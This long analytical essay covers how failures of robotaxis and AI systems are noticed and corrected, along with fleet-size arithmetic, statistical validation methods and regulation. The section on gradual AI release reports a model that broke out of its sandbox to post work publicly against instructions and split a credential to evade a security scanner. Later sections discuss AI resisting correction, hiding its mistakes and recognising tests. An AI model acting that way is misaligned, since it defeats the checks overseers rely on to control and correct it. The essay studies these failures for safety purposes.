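When OpenAI discovered that its models were misusing an internal software system, it could still revoke their access and patch the flaws. Correcting mistakes after the fact always depends on someone noticing the failure and on the failure leaving someone able to respond. Engineers must also be able to find the cause and fix it before the failure has repeated many times.

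### Noticing, surviving and finding the cause

OpenAI's models had misused that system for more than two months before a crash revealed the misuse. People outside a company usually know even less. By August 2023, San Francisco had received almost 600 reports of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The city thought this was probably a fraction of the true number, and neither Waymo nor its rival Cruise disclosed its own count.

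A company can also see an event without treating it as a failure, especially if nobody was hurt. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even if it ends harmlessly, because similar events will eventually cause harm as the fleet grows.

A later fix can't help someone killed by the first failure, but it can protect everyone else if an organisation is still able to make it. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Its engineers soon had no fleet to which they could apply whatever they had learned from the accident.

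Finding the cause of a failure can be difficult even with good recordings. Koopman suspects that it is harder in "end-to-end" systems, where one learned model does most of the processing that turns camera images into steering. Engineers can see that such a system keeps making the same mistake without knowing which training examples would correct it.

### One flaw in two fleets

Whether a fix arrives in time depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Suppose a flaw causes one failure every ten million miles on average, and engineers need four weeks after the first failure to repair it. The expected number of repeats is

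miles driven per week × weeks to repair / average miles between failures

| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per week | 1 million | 100 million |
| Average wait for the first failure | 10 weeks | 17 hours |
| Miles driven during the repair | 4 million | 400 million |
| Expected repeats during the repair | 0.4 | 40 |
| Chance of at least one repeat | 33% | almost 100% |
| Expected failures in total | 1.4 | 41 |

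Both fleets run equally good software, but the large one has about 29 times as many failures before the repair is ready. If one failure in a hundred kills somebody, the chance of at least one death is about 1.4% in the small fleet and 34% in the large one.

The large fleet is still better for an individual passenger. Over a year that includes the repair, the small fleet has one such failure per 37 million miles and the large fleet has one per 127 million, because the flaw shows up sooner in the large fleet, which then drives many more miles without it. A city's total accidents can therefore rise while each trip becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

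Engineers would have to repair the flaw in less than seven hours to limit the large fleet to 0.4 expected repeats. Few could diagnose, retrain and test a driving system that fast, but engineers might be able to keep the cars away from the dangerous situation. If that restriction took effect after one day, the large fleet would have about 1.4 expected repeats instead of 40.

Repairing a fault can take weeks. With Waymo's school-bus fault, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the day the last car received the update.

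### When every car meets the surprise at once

The calculation assumes that failures happen one at a time. In a correlated failure, many copies of a system fail together because they encounter the same event and respond in the same way.

Suppose each of 800 cars is stalled 1% of the time. If the cars stall independently, about eight are stalled at any moment, and almost never more than 20. If one event stalls all 800 together for 1% of the time, the average is still eight, but a city prepared for eight stalled cars has to deal with 800.

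San Francisco had a partial version of this on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual, the assistants fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them.

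According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time. Even with every assistant on duty, there was one for about every 36 cars, which is enough only if the cars need help at different times.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so no more than 829 can have stalled, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number at more than 1,500. The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, so some must have stopped more than once, but Waymo didn't say how many different cars stopped. It also warned that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that only an expert review of each stop could show for certain whether the car had needed outside help.

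More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which is consistent with the remaining 4%.

Waymo at first withheld these figures, citing trade secrets when officials asked at a hearing on 9 January how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the count three weeks later but said it still claimed the right to keep such data confidential in future.

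### Ambulances, fire engines and a busy hotline

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service about nine minutes later.

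The city was supposed to be able to reach Waymo through a hotline for first responders. Its dispatchers called 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's facilities had also lost power that afternoon. One event had stalled the cars, overwhelmed the people who help them and tied up the hotline for reporting them. A fallback gives much less protection if the emergency that makes it necessary also disables it.

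Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals, so that staff can step in sooner. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer have to ask for help at every doubtful signal. It also gave its hotline staff more training. But at a city hearing in March, its representatives declined to say how many cars there are for each remote operator, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

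A different cause soon produced a similar jam. After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymos were stranded in heavy traffic around the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

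The blackout patch may have worked perfectly without helping that night, because the traffic lights weren't the problem. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December jam looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, the useful fix for this class of failure is a way to clear many stuck cars off the road quickly, whatever has stopped them.

### Small failures as warnings

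Near misses and minor incidents can teach engineers about a danger with much less harm than a serious accident. If one in a hundred failures of a certain kind injures somebody, an average of 99 harmless ones come first. A company that investigates the first failure and repairs the flaw will usually do so before anyone is hurt. This is the best reply to the objection that learning from failure requires a disaster, and aviation's confidential reporting of near misses uses the same reasoning.

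Small incidents are less informative about a severe event that differs from them in kind, and a large enough change in scale can create such a difference. Waymo says that asking for confirmation at dark traffic signals had worked well in smaller power cuts. The six assistants in the earlier example can handle 180 requests an hour, so power cuts that produce 120, 150 or 170 leave no lasting backlog, but one that produces 200 overwhelms them. An engineer who studied only the smaller cuts would see no failure to correct.

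San Francisco did have a different kind of warning. Its fire department wrote about 50 reports in 2023 of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the city's slides from that year. The reports showed that a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine, but not how a company would cope with hundreds of cars in difficulty at once. Someone had to anticipate that problem, and a simple calculation comparing requests for help with available staff might have been enough.

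After Waymo mishandled a blackout, Koopman told Reuters, in an analysis carried by Cyprus Mail, that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand some proof that the company could handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. An earthquake might cut the mobile network as well as the power, and then the cars could neither request help nor receive word that they were in a blackout.

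### Releasing AI systems gradually

OpenAI argues that gradual release lets developers and society learn from real use while the stakes are still limited. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it published in July, gives a detailed example. The company gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a model it had built that could work by itself for very long periods.

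In one internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It was instructed to post the result only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but instead followed the rules of the public contest it was working on, which called for posting to GitHub. The model was in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. After searching for about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its work.

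In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential in the model's code and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the whole credential never appeared in the code the scanner checked.

OpenAI paused access. Its engineers turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole task, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something forbidden. When they replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

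All four conditions held well enough here. The failures did little harm, and staff noticed them, understood them and responded before release. The replay is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it tested the safeguards on kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also could not undo the effect of the GitHub post. It quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. This did no damage in a programming contest, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous discovery either.

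### The argument that there is no second try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that fixing mistakes after they are observed will fail once a system can overpower or outwit everyone who might switch it off. Developers can correct a system while it is too weak to stop them, but a serious failure in a more powerful one may leave no one able to correct it. Safety methods developed on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time they were used on such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

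Their argument still holds if some failures are recoverable and patches work until a fatal one occurs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer releases ten systems, each more capable than the last, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a way that earlier systems did not show. The chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. That risk is tolerable in exchange for ten better systems if the developer can recover, but otherwise it is a risk of losing control permanently.

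Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get safety right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. Weaker systems already cheat, mislead people and get around restrictions, so researchers can study these problems and test remedies on systems they can still switch off.

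Clara Collier (2025) makes a related objection in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk. She thinks the book's case relies on a sudden leap in capability. If progress is gradual, developers will already have experience with an only slightly weaker system when they reach each new one.

Gradual progress would help, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. A system only slightly more capable than the last could be the first able to resist correction, just as a slightly larger power cut can be the first to overwhelm the assistants. OpenAI's account contains evidence for both sides. Its earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so their good behaviour there was a poor guide to how a more persistent model would behave. But the new model misbehaved during limited use, and the company could easily pause it.

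The disagreement is therefore about whether warnings will keep arriving before an irreversible failure, and whether developers will understand them in time. Unlike a driverless car that misreads a road sign, a capable AI system might try to hide its mistakes, and developers could then lose the ability to notice failures before they lost the ability to correct them. Christiano's reply gives good reason to study weaker systems closely, but much less reason to build a system that could resist correction and count on repairing it afterwards.

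### Who pays for the lesson

OpenAI's staff ran into most of their model's failures themselves, whereas a robotaxi company discovers many of its cars' failures on public streets, among people who never chose to take part.

Passengers at least decide to get in, and California's rules provide for telling them about the service and getting their consent, but they may not fully understand the risk. In May 2026, a couple were riding in a Waymo when it drove through a construction zone and police chased it. One of them remembered telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo," according to CBS News.

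Nobody asked the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance, or the children whose school buses the cars drove past in Austin, whether they accepted the risk. Local News Matters says San Francisco's residents and visitors gave Waymo priceless research and development during the blackout. First responders also helped by moving stalled cars when they had emergencies to attend to. City officials told Waymo that this wasn't the responders' job, and the company's representatives acknowledged the point.

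Consent can't be the whole test, however, because human drivers also endanger people who never agreed to it. Delaying autonomous cars also leads to injuries, and the people hurt wouldn't have agreed to the delay either. Waymo reports about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its benchmark for human drivers. If its fleet normally drove four million miles a week, and people drove those trips at the benchmark rate during a four-week pause, there would be about 50 more crashes with injuries.

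That is a strong argument against stopping the whole service over every fault, but a weak one against a narrow restriction. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the city's roads while children travel to and from school, which would give up only a small part of the benefit. A child may well be safer overall in a city with many Waymos, but she is safer still if the company also stays away from her bus stop until it has shown that its cars will wait for a stopped school bus. California's DMV took this approach when it banned Waymo from freeways until the company demonstrates an effective correction.

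People harmed by a failure that reveals a flaw also have a claim to know what the flaw was. Waymo's count of stops in the blackout is useful to the city's emergency planners and to other robotaxi companies such as Tesla and Zoox. If each company keeps such data to itself, another fleet may block an ambulance before its engineers discover the same problem.

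## What validation before deployment can show

Waymo has to show California's DMV that it has corrected its driverless cars' failures in construction zones before the cars can return to the state's freeways. A company releasing a new autonomous system has a harder task, because it has to show that every kind of failure is rare enough. The simplest evidence is a long period of operation without a failure, and elementary probability is enough to calculate how long that period has to be.

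### Counting miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of the other miles. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A clean record doesn't prove that p is zero, but if p were large, the record would have been a fluke. Testers who want 95% confidence rule out every value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

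n ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so after n miles without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n per mile.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used this kind of reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used a human-driving rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing ln 20 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

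If somebody dies during the test, the fleet may still be as safe as human drivers, but it has to drive further to show that.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

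Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances, so a company can't get the proof before it carries passengers. Releasing the cars without it might save more lives than waiting, but RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that crashes by a technology that isn't quite ready could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

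Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, and at four million miles a week they could cover 275 million in about 16 months. But Waymo could drive that far only because it had already released the cars. The 2016 conclusion still holds for deaths and for evidence gathered before release.

Validation before deployment is more practical for more common kinds of harm. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers on this measure. A test fleet of 200 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, could cover that distance in about 16 months.

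### When the target is one failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Aviation engineers commonly aim for at most one failure per billion hours in any system whose failure could bring down an airliner. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 342 years for a thousand running in parallel.

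In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined the possible ways to avoid excessive testing and found none that worked. Reliability-growth models, such as Jelinski and Moranda's, don't remove the need for it because they extrapolate from observed failures, and a program close to the reliability target produces hardly any.

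Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can take over when another fails. Suppose each of two versions fails on one flight in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult problems. If the second version also fails in just 1% of the cases where the first does, both fail on one flight in a million, a hundred times as often. To rule out joint failures that rare, engineers would need the same enormous test they were trying to avoid.

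Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a tester should believe after a clean record. Suppose the tester begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

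with the integral taken over all rates from zero upwards. If s equals t, the answer is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has about even odds of running for another year, and only a 9% chance of running for ten more. A tester who gives more weight to low rates at the start gets somewhat better odds. With one common choice, the chance of another year rises from 50% to 71%, which is still no basis for carrying passengers.

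The formula does support modest claims. After 990 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of running for another ten without one. Littlewood wrote in his later review that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he thinks that merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

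If an emergency shutdown program is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure as evidence that it meets that limit. At one minute per test, the whole set takes about two days, and engineers can repeat it whenever they change the program.

### What a patch does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Once engineers patch it, its clean record applies only to the earlier version. If they keep patching it, they keep replacing the version whose record was supposed to show that the previous repairs had worked.

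The strict response is to restart the mileage count after every software change. If a company driving four million miles a week releases new software every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. That is enough to compare its serious-injury rate with that of human drivers, if no serious injuries occur, but far too little to compare death rates. With weekly releases, no version would drive far enough for either comparison.

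If regulators make restarting the mile count a condition of staying on the road, they also give companies a reason not to fix faults. A company with 200 million clean miles might leave a known fault alone to protect its record. A better rule would let the company repair the fault at once but limit what it can claim about the new version.

The number of lines changed in a software update is a poor guide to whether miles driven before it are still evidence of the system's safety. Companies would rather argue that they are, because the change was small. But Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with an update to a different feature, and retraining can also worsen a system's performance on unrelated tasks.

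It is better to compare what the two versions do. Engineers can run both on the same recordings and look for moments when their decisions differ. If they find no dangerous difference in 30 million recorded miles, the rule of three limits such differences to one per 10 million miles on roads like those in the recordings. The old record can then support a claim about the new version down to roughly that rate. To preserve a claim based on 275 million miles, the company would need about 275 million miles of recordings as well. (It would also have to allow for the fact that recorded traffic can't react to the new version.)

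A company's history of patches also helps estimate the risk of the next one. If its last 300 patches introduced no serious fault, the chance that the next one will is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. After only 50 such patches, the limit is about 6%. These limits assume that the next patch is similar to the earlier ones, so a record of small corrections doesn't show that a complete retraining is safe.

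### Carrying old evidence forward

Bayesian methods offer a compromise between ignoring the old record and accepting all of it. An assessor starts with a degree of confidence based on other evidence, such as design reviews, and updates it as the system operates. Critics object that the starting assumptions can decide the result. Researchers at City University in London developed conservative versions in which the assessor specifies only a few beliefs and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with them.

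Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any test, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than ε. The assessor wants to know whether it is below a limit p. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and just above p if not. After t miles without a death, confidence that the fleet meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

With p at the human rate and ε at a tenth of it, the distance needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

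| Confidence before the test | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with even odds needs slightly more driving than Kalra and Paddock's method requires, while one who starts at 90% needs about a quarter as much.

The same reasoning applies to a patch. Suppose the second assessor's fleet has driven its 76 million miles and reached 95%, and the company then changes the software. To keep the sums simple, assume that a bad patch raises a safe fleet's death rate to just above the human rate, that a good patch leaves it at a tenth of the human rate, and that no patch makes a fleet safe if it was already too dangerous.

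| Chance that the patch is bad | Further miles needed, counting the old record | Further miles needed, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million | 86 million |
| 5% | 73 million | 119 million |
| 20% | 183 million | 204 million |

The old driving record saves the company most of the driving needed to validate the patched system if the patch is very likely to be harmless, but almost none of it if there is a one-in-five chance that the patch did serious harm.

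This is a fair way to settle the dispute over restarting, but the assessor still has to justify the 90% and the 1%. A company could pick numbers that give the answer it wants. In the last row of the first table, for example, someone who starts at 95% confidence needs no test. The starting confidence should therefore come from evidence that outsiders can examine, and the company should commit to that figure before seeing the results.

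### Testing chosen situations

Ordinary driving is an inefficient test because most of it is uneventful. A company can learn more from each run by choosing the situation. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once per million miles. If the car handles 3,000 varied simulations of this without a crash, its failure rate in this situation is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That amounts to at most one crash from this cause per billion miles. Road testing would need three billion miles without such a crash to show the same thing.

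This result depends on the simulator behaving like the road and on the 3,000 versions resembling those that occur in real traffic. It also covers only this situation. To estimate the total risk, the company would add up the results for every scenario on its list, then add an allowance for scenarios missing from the list. A Good–Turing estimate from road data can suggest how large that allowance should be, but simulation can't.

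Engineers can also use software to search for failures. The program varies details such as the child's speed and the position of the parked cars, and keeps the variations that bring the car closer to a collision. Within a few hundred runs, it may find a crash that random testing would take millions of runs to find. Zeng and colleagues used this kind of search to find the flaws in their checkers.

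A search for failures doesn't measure how often a system fails, because engineers deliberately design it to find bad situations. If it finds nothing, either the system is sound or the search is poor. Engineers can partly distinguish the two by planting known faults. A search that finds 18 of 20 planted faults deserves more trust than one that finds five, as long as the planted faults resemble real ones.

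### Making rare failures common

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate a system's real-world failure rate from a test that deliberately includes dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality. They weight each result by how often its situation occurs in reality divided by how often it occurs in the test.

Suppose that in one encounter in 100,000 the car ahead brakes very hard, and that one in 100 of those encounters ends in a crash. The true chance of such a crash is one in ten million per encounter, so a simulator that copied real traffic would need about a billion runs to produce 100 crashes. If the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half the runs, 20,000 runs produce about 100. Hard braking is now 50,000 times as common as on the road, so the tester divides by 50,000:

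(100 / 20,000) / 50,000 = 1 in 10 million

The estimate is correct to within about 20% in either direction, for one fifty-thousandth of the work.

But the tester has to know in advance which situations are dangerous. Suppose that in one of every million ordinary encounters, low sun blinds the car's cameras and causes a crash. That is ten times the risk from hard braking, but the test has only 10,000 runs without hard braking, so there is a 99% chance that none of them includes such a crash. The tester would then report one-eleventh of the true risk, with what looks like a small margin of error.

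The estimated crash rate is also only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If drivers in a new city brake hard ten times as often as assumed, the real crash rate there will be ten times the estimate.

### What a proof covers

In a formal proof, engineers describe the system and its surroundings mathematically and prove that the system can't enter a dangerous state under the stated assumptions. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, and like the Simplex architecture, it can cover situations that nobody has listed.

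A proof is also more likely than most validation results to remain valid after a patch. In a Simplex system, engineers can change the complex driving software as often as they like without redoing the proof, as long as the simple controller, the monitor and their connections stay the same.

As with Simplex, the weakness is in the assumptions about brakes and sensors. If those assumptions fail once per 10 million miles, the proof alone can't support a claim of a lower failure rate.

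Engineers then have to measure how often the assumptions fail, and the rule of three applies to that measurement too. But an assumption can fail without causing a crash, and the car can sometimes record the failure. Whenever the car brakes, it can check whether it slowed as much as the proof assumes. Engineers could therefore learn from a fleet's records within days that the braking assumption is wrong on wet roads, before anyone is hurt.

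### Forecasting what an AI model will do at scale

Developers of AI models have an advantage over carmakers because they can run thousands of tests in an hour. But a popular model answers billions of requests, so a response too rare to appear in testing may still occur every day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such responses from a smaller test. A model's answers are partly random, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. For most queries this probability is practically zero. The danger comes from the queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set will usually include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows.

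An invented example shows how a developer could extend the pattern.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (tested) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 3 |

With each tenfold increase in queries, the number of zeros in the odds halves, so −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability, rises by the same amount each time. A straight line through the first three values of this quantity therefore gives the forecasts. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer with a probability of one in 100 million to appear, because the probability of a specified answer can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each word or part of a word in it.

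A model might give no bad answers in a small test, even though the forecast is that at least one query among a million will get a bad answer about a third of the times it is asked. The developer can then correct the model before releasing it. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts of behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test.

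That is a large extension, but a test of 10,000 queries would support a forecast for only ten million, far fewer than the billions of requests in the paper's example of deployment. The developer also has to specify the behaviour beforehand and test queries like those that users will send. If users learn a new trick and share it, the worst queries will no longer follow the old pattern. The forecast also applies to only one version of the model, though repeating a test of 10,000 queries after each patch takes far less effort than driving 275 million miles.

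Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues claimed in a 2025 paper that large language models can often detect this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) cites their work and imitates the conditions of real use before release. This should help if it makes the test harder to recognise, but it can't show what a model will do with tools or users that the simulation leaves out.

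### What the law asks before release

US federal law requires little of this evidence from carmakers. They certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not how well software drives. States can require more, as California does with its permits.

Federal law requires more of a company after a failure. A company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and provide a free remedy. NHTSA doesn't normally test the remedy before the company releases it. If failures continue, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate, as it did with Waymo's school-bus update.

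After a recall query, NHTSA may take no further action, or the company may widen its recall or issue another one. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether the company has met its duty to remedy the defect, and can order specific steps if it hasn't. The company may also face fines. This process is a legally enforced form of fly-fix-fly, in which the government checks the repair, but usually after the repaired cars have been on the road for months.

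The United Nations took a different approach on 24 June 2026, when its forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and credible test methods, including for simulation, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

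Nobody can show by test driving alone that a car meets that last requirement for deaths, so manufacturers will have to combine simulation, track tests and road trials in one argument. Inspectors will have to judge whether that argument is sound as well as whether the car passes a test.

WAM expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the forum adopted it, but the secretary of the working party responsible said January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date is more likely for countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, because new regulations under it normally have a waiting period of about six months. Those countries also accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to do so.

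UN regulations generally require a manufacturer that changes an approved vehicle to notify the approval authority, which decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle. This is compatible with both positions on restarting the count. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the regulations as definitive validation of the technology.

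### Retesting weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt and try to defeat them. If the way a weapon operates changes, for example because it has learned from new data, the weapon must be tested again to show that its safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* summarises these requirements for Congress.

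The rule doesn't require anyone to repeat every earlier test, so officials still have to judge how far a change reaches.

The 2023 directive may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as still pending on 24 July. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* presents the directive as central to a debate over whether military AI has adequate safeguards.

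A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September puts more weight on speed for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplicated work when nothing has changed. But after a patch, somebody has to decide that the patch creates new risk before ordering the review that might reveal that risk. Under such a rule, Waymo's engineers would have had no obvious reason to order a review of the update that led its cars past school buses.

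Rules also need people to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of these projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten can't represent all 300. Still, a Pentagon office that helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of ten positions by February.

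| Rules | Before release | After a fix |
|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles | The company certifies its own vehicles | NHTSA can investigate whether the fix was adequate |
| UN driverless systems | Safety case, audit and credible tests | Continued monitoring, and the authority decides whether the old approval still applies |
| US weapons, under the 2023 directive | Realistic testing, including against adaptive opponents | Further testing if the change alters how the weapon operates |

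For AI models, release may be too late for the first check. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases for training runs. Its own models showed the need for this when they misused an internal software system during training.

### A claim that a company can defend

A company can make an honest safety claim before it has seen every situation, if it states where the claim applies. Suppose a robotaxi company has driven one version of its software for 14.3 million miles, with test drivers aboard who never had to intervene to prevent a serious crash. It could claim, with 95% confidence, that this version causes a serious-injury crash at most once per 4.8 million miles on the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour and outside flood alerts. The claim doesn't cover deaths, snow, a second city or the next version.

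The company should also state the remaining risk in terms residents can picture. If the fleet will drive 200 million miles a year, that limit would allow up to 42 serious-injury crashes in that time. The true number may be much lower, as it is for Waymo, but the test hasn't shown that. Residents may accept the risk because human drivers would cause about as many, or they may ask the company to start with fewer cars.

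Monitoring can then correct the claim, and a stopping rule can limit the harm if the claim is wrong. Suppose the company expects to match Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and drives four million miles a week. It should have about 2.7 injury crashes a week, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. Suppose it also promises to pause after ten in one week. A fleet that performs as expected would trigger the pause about once in 40 years. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 93% chance of triggering it in the first week.

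Before release, the company needs to write down when it will pause the system and give that rule to the regulator, because it will be tempted to reinterpret crashes once a pause would cost it money. It should also write down what would justify resuming, such as a diagnosed cause and a fix that works on incidents the engineers didn't use to develop it.

A rule based on weekly crash totals would miss some of the most important failures. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times before the school district asked in writing for answers, and none of those incidents would have counted as an injury crash. For failures like this, the company can name a single event that triggers a restriction. For example, after the first confirmed violation, it could adopt the restriction that Austin's school district requested and keep it in place until engineers know the cause.
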